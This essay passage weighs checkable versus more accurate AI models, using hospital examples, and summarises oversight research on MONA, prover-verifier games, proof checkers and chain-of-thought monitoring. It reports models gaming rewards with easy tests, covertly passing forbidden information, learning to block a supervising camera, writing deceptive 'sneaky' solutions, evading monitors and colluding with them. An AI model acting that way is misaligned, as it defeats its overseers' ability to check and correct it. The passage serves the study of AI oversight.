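If nobody can reliably extract what a model knows, a hospital might still prefer a less accurate model that its staff can check. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, an unrestricted model makes 40 errors and reviewers catch 10% of them. They correct four and miss 36. A model restricted to accepted features makes 60 errors. To leave fewer than 36, the reviewers must catch more than 24 of the 60, or 40%. In general:

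break-even catch rate = 1 − (errors left by the unrestricted model / errors made by the restricted model)

The restricted model can therefore be worth using despite making 50% more errors, but only if accepted reasons make reviewers more than four times as likely to notice an error. If reviewers catch 30% of its errors, 42 remain, and the restricted model is the worse choice.

The requirement is probably stricter than 40%, because the errors that the restriction causes are the hardest to catch for reviewers who use the same criteria. Suppose the restricted model makes the same 40 errors as the other model, plus 20 for patients who have only sign B. For those 20, the model's explanation might be that the patient has none of the accepted signs. This is true, and a reviewer who uses the same signs will agree with the prediction. If she can't catch any of the 20, she must catch more than 24 of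 the other 40, or over 60%.

Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. If they catch 70% of the restricted model's errors, 18 remain. But if they also reverse 3% of its 940 correct decisions, they add about 28 errors, for a total of about 46. People who override formulas have long had this problem, because the reasons for an exception can look better than they are.

No study has measured all these rates for the same model with and without the restriction. Familiar reasons may not raise the catch rate. In a study by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made lay readers more likely to follow the AI's mistakes, though an expert checking a faithful explanation might do much better.

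### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Instead of restricting a model's features, developers can restrict how it learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, propose such a method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It concerns tasks with several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for good results, each step gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

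credit for a step = its own reward + the rewards of later steps

This lets a model discover a strange first step that pays off later, even if nobody understands why. The later reward may come from a brilliant plan or from exploiting a fault in the scoring. MONA cuts the connection to later rewards:

credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be. The overseer can look far ahead, but the model gets no credit for a benefit that the overseer did not foresee.

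In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software, and earned a reward if the software passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the quality of the tests, and the model got no credit for writing them when the software later passed, so it had no incentive to make them easy.

Another experiment resembles the leakage in concept bottleneck models. A model had to process loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, but a flawed reward favoured decisions that depended on it. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass information about nationality from one step to the next in a disguised form. MONA did not reward the first step for helping the second use nationality, and the model did not learn to pass the information on. In a third task, MONA also prevented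 a simulated agent from learning to block a camera that was meant to supervise it, which would have earned it extra rewards.

Training with MONA lowered the measured reward in these tasks, but the lost reward had come from cheating, so the result was closer to what the researchers wanted. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose on a task where the surprising plan is a good one. It could lose plans such as AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, which looked like a waste of time by ordinary chess principles. A grandmaster rating each move without seeing the rest of the plan might have given the first bishop move a low rating, and a program trained on those ratings would have been unlikely to learn it.

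However, an overseer only has to recognise a good step, not think of it. A grandmaster might approve the bishop move after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The accuracy lost under MONA should then depend on how often experts fail to recognise a good step even with help, which could be much less often than they fail to think of one.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach leaves the model free to choose its steps but rewards answers that a weaker system can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this approach on school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

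The training alternated between the verifier and the prover. The researchers trained the verifier on solutions they knew to be right or wrong, then trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers then trained the next verifier on the sneaky solutions, and it learned to detect subtler mistakes. Helpful solutions therefore had to be clear enough for the verifier to distinguish them from increasingly convincing wrong ones.

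People benefited as well, although the training used only the small model as a checker. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors when checking them.

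Training for clear, checkable answers improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Suppose a model starts with 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and training for correctness alone would reduce them to 60. Training for checkable answers would then reduce them to 80. If reviewers catch 10% of the 60 errors, 54 remain, so they must catch more than 32.5% of the 80 for the clearer model to end up with fewer errors.

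This is one of the few direct measurements of how much accuracy a language model loses when it is trained to give checkable answers, but it does not measure the accuracy lost by limiting a model to accepted features. The prover was not limited to a list of reasons, and every school mathematics problem has a solution in terms people accept. The prover lost accuracy because training rewarded clarity and correctness at the same time.

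*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests that dividing the work between two models could avoid the loss of accuracy. One model trains only to find correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution in a form that a weaker system can check, while keeping the original answer.

In mathematics, it doesn't matter much whether the translation reflects how the first model found the answer, because a valid argument establishes the answer however it was found. It matters more in medicine, where signs such as a fever and a fast pulse make sepsis more likely but do not prove it. A translator that searched a patient's record for accepted signs in favour of a prediction would often find some. This could produce an accurate prediction with reasons that had nothing to do with it, as in the second response from the invented example.

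### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

Reviewers can check some results without knowing the reasoning behind them. Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, whether the person who found them used a clever method or guessed. A reviewer who can check results this easily has no reason to restrict how a model reaches them.

Proof checkers extend this to difficult mathematics. The widely used checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A mathematician can accept the result without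 finding the steps natural or knowing what else the models tried.

A checker can also be stricter than expert reviewers. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

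People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list is never out of order, so the proof would be valid but useless. The statement should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and only someone who understands the program's purpose can notice that this is missing. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts have much less to review.

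### Why medicine has to wait for outcomes

No comparable checker exists for a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis or die within a year, because a patient's future cannot be deduced from the record. Two people with identical records can have different outcomes, so a prediction can turn out right or wrong whether or not it was well founded. A single result is therefore little evidence of how good a model is.

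Judging a model by its outcomes takes many cases. If one model is wrong 4% of the time and another 6%, as in the break-even example, researchers need about 1,900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. For the colorectal cancer network, which predicted deaths within five years, they would have to wait five years after the last prediction to know all the outcomes, and by then the hospital may be using a different model.

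Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was right. If a patient stays well after a model predicts sepsis and doctors give antibiotics, either the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. The pneumonia records had the same problem, because intensive care made asthma look protective. A randomised trial can show whether using a model helps patients on average, but not which individual predictions were right.

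Some diagnoses are closer to mathematics because a test can confirm them. The vitamin C result confirmed the scurvy diagnosis regardless of how MAI-DxO had arrived at it, and heart monitoring could likewise confirm the ECG network's warnings. This works best when the test is cheap, safe and quick. It doesn't work for a patient who needs antibiotics before the blood culture is ready, or for patients whom the model wrongly clears, because nobody will order the test for them.

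### Reasoning that leaves no text to check

When outcomes come too late, a reviewer may rely instead on a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described this text as a new opportunity for oversight because reviewers can search it for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also warned that the opportunity was fragile and that developers' choices could affect it.

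The text can be informative on hard problems because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a problem needs more computation than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, much as a person uses paper for long division, so the text is part of the calculation. If the model can solve the problem without the text, it may have given the same answer anyway.

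Models can solve increasingly hard problems without written working. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this using mathematics problems rated by how long a strong student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes without written working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the earlier models tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the institute's full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

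OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to ordinary progress. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes in model design improved this ability too. Later stages of training could also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect the two together to make more intelligent systems harder to monitor.

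Both trends weaken a rule about stated reasons. A doctor can make a sepsis prediction in minutes, so a model may already be able to make one without writing anything down, although times for mathematics problems do not translate directly to medicine. A model with good control over its text can also follow a rule to cite only accepted signs perfectly while its prediction still depends on the hour of the blood test, so better compliance would not be evidence of better reasoning.

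Training may counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to please one. It made chains of thought easier to monitor in three models where they had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed them or taught the model to evade a monitor. In other models, it also made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

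The reward measures whether the text predicts the output, so a chain of thought can score well without giving the reasons for that output. For example, one that stated "sepsis" and then listed a fever would predict the answer very well, even if the fever had not influenced it.

Even a perfectly informative text does not help if the reviewer misses the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is too weak or if it is another AI system that colludes with the model.

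Models that are harder to monitor won't necessarily do more harm, because models may also be getting safer, as *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) notes. The break-even example shows how greater safety could offset weaker monitoring. If a new model makes 20 errors instead of 40 and reviewers catch none, 20 remain, fewer than the 36 left by the old model. But a hospital can calculate this only if it knows how many errors the new model makes, and where outcomes are hidden or slow to appear, it may have been relying on the reviewers to find out.

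Restricting a model's inputs works equally well whether or not its reasoning is visible, because the restrictions don't depend on what the model writes. But they are harder to enforce on a language model, which reads notes as well as numbers. If a hospital deleted the hour of the blood test, a nurse's note that she called the doctor in the middle of the night would still reveal much of the same information.
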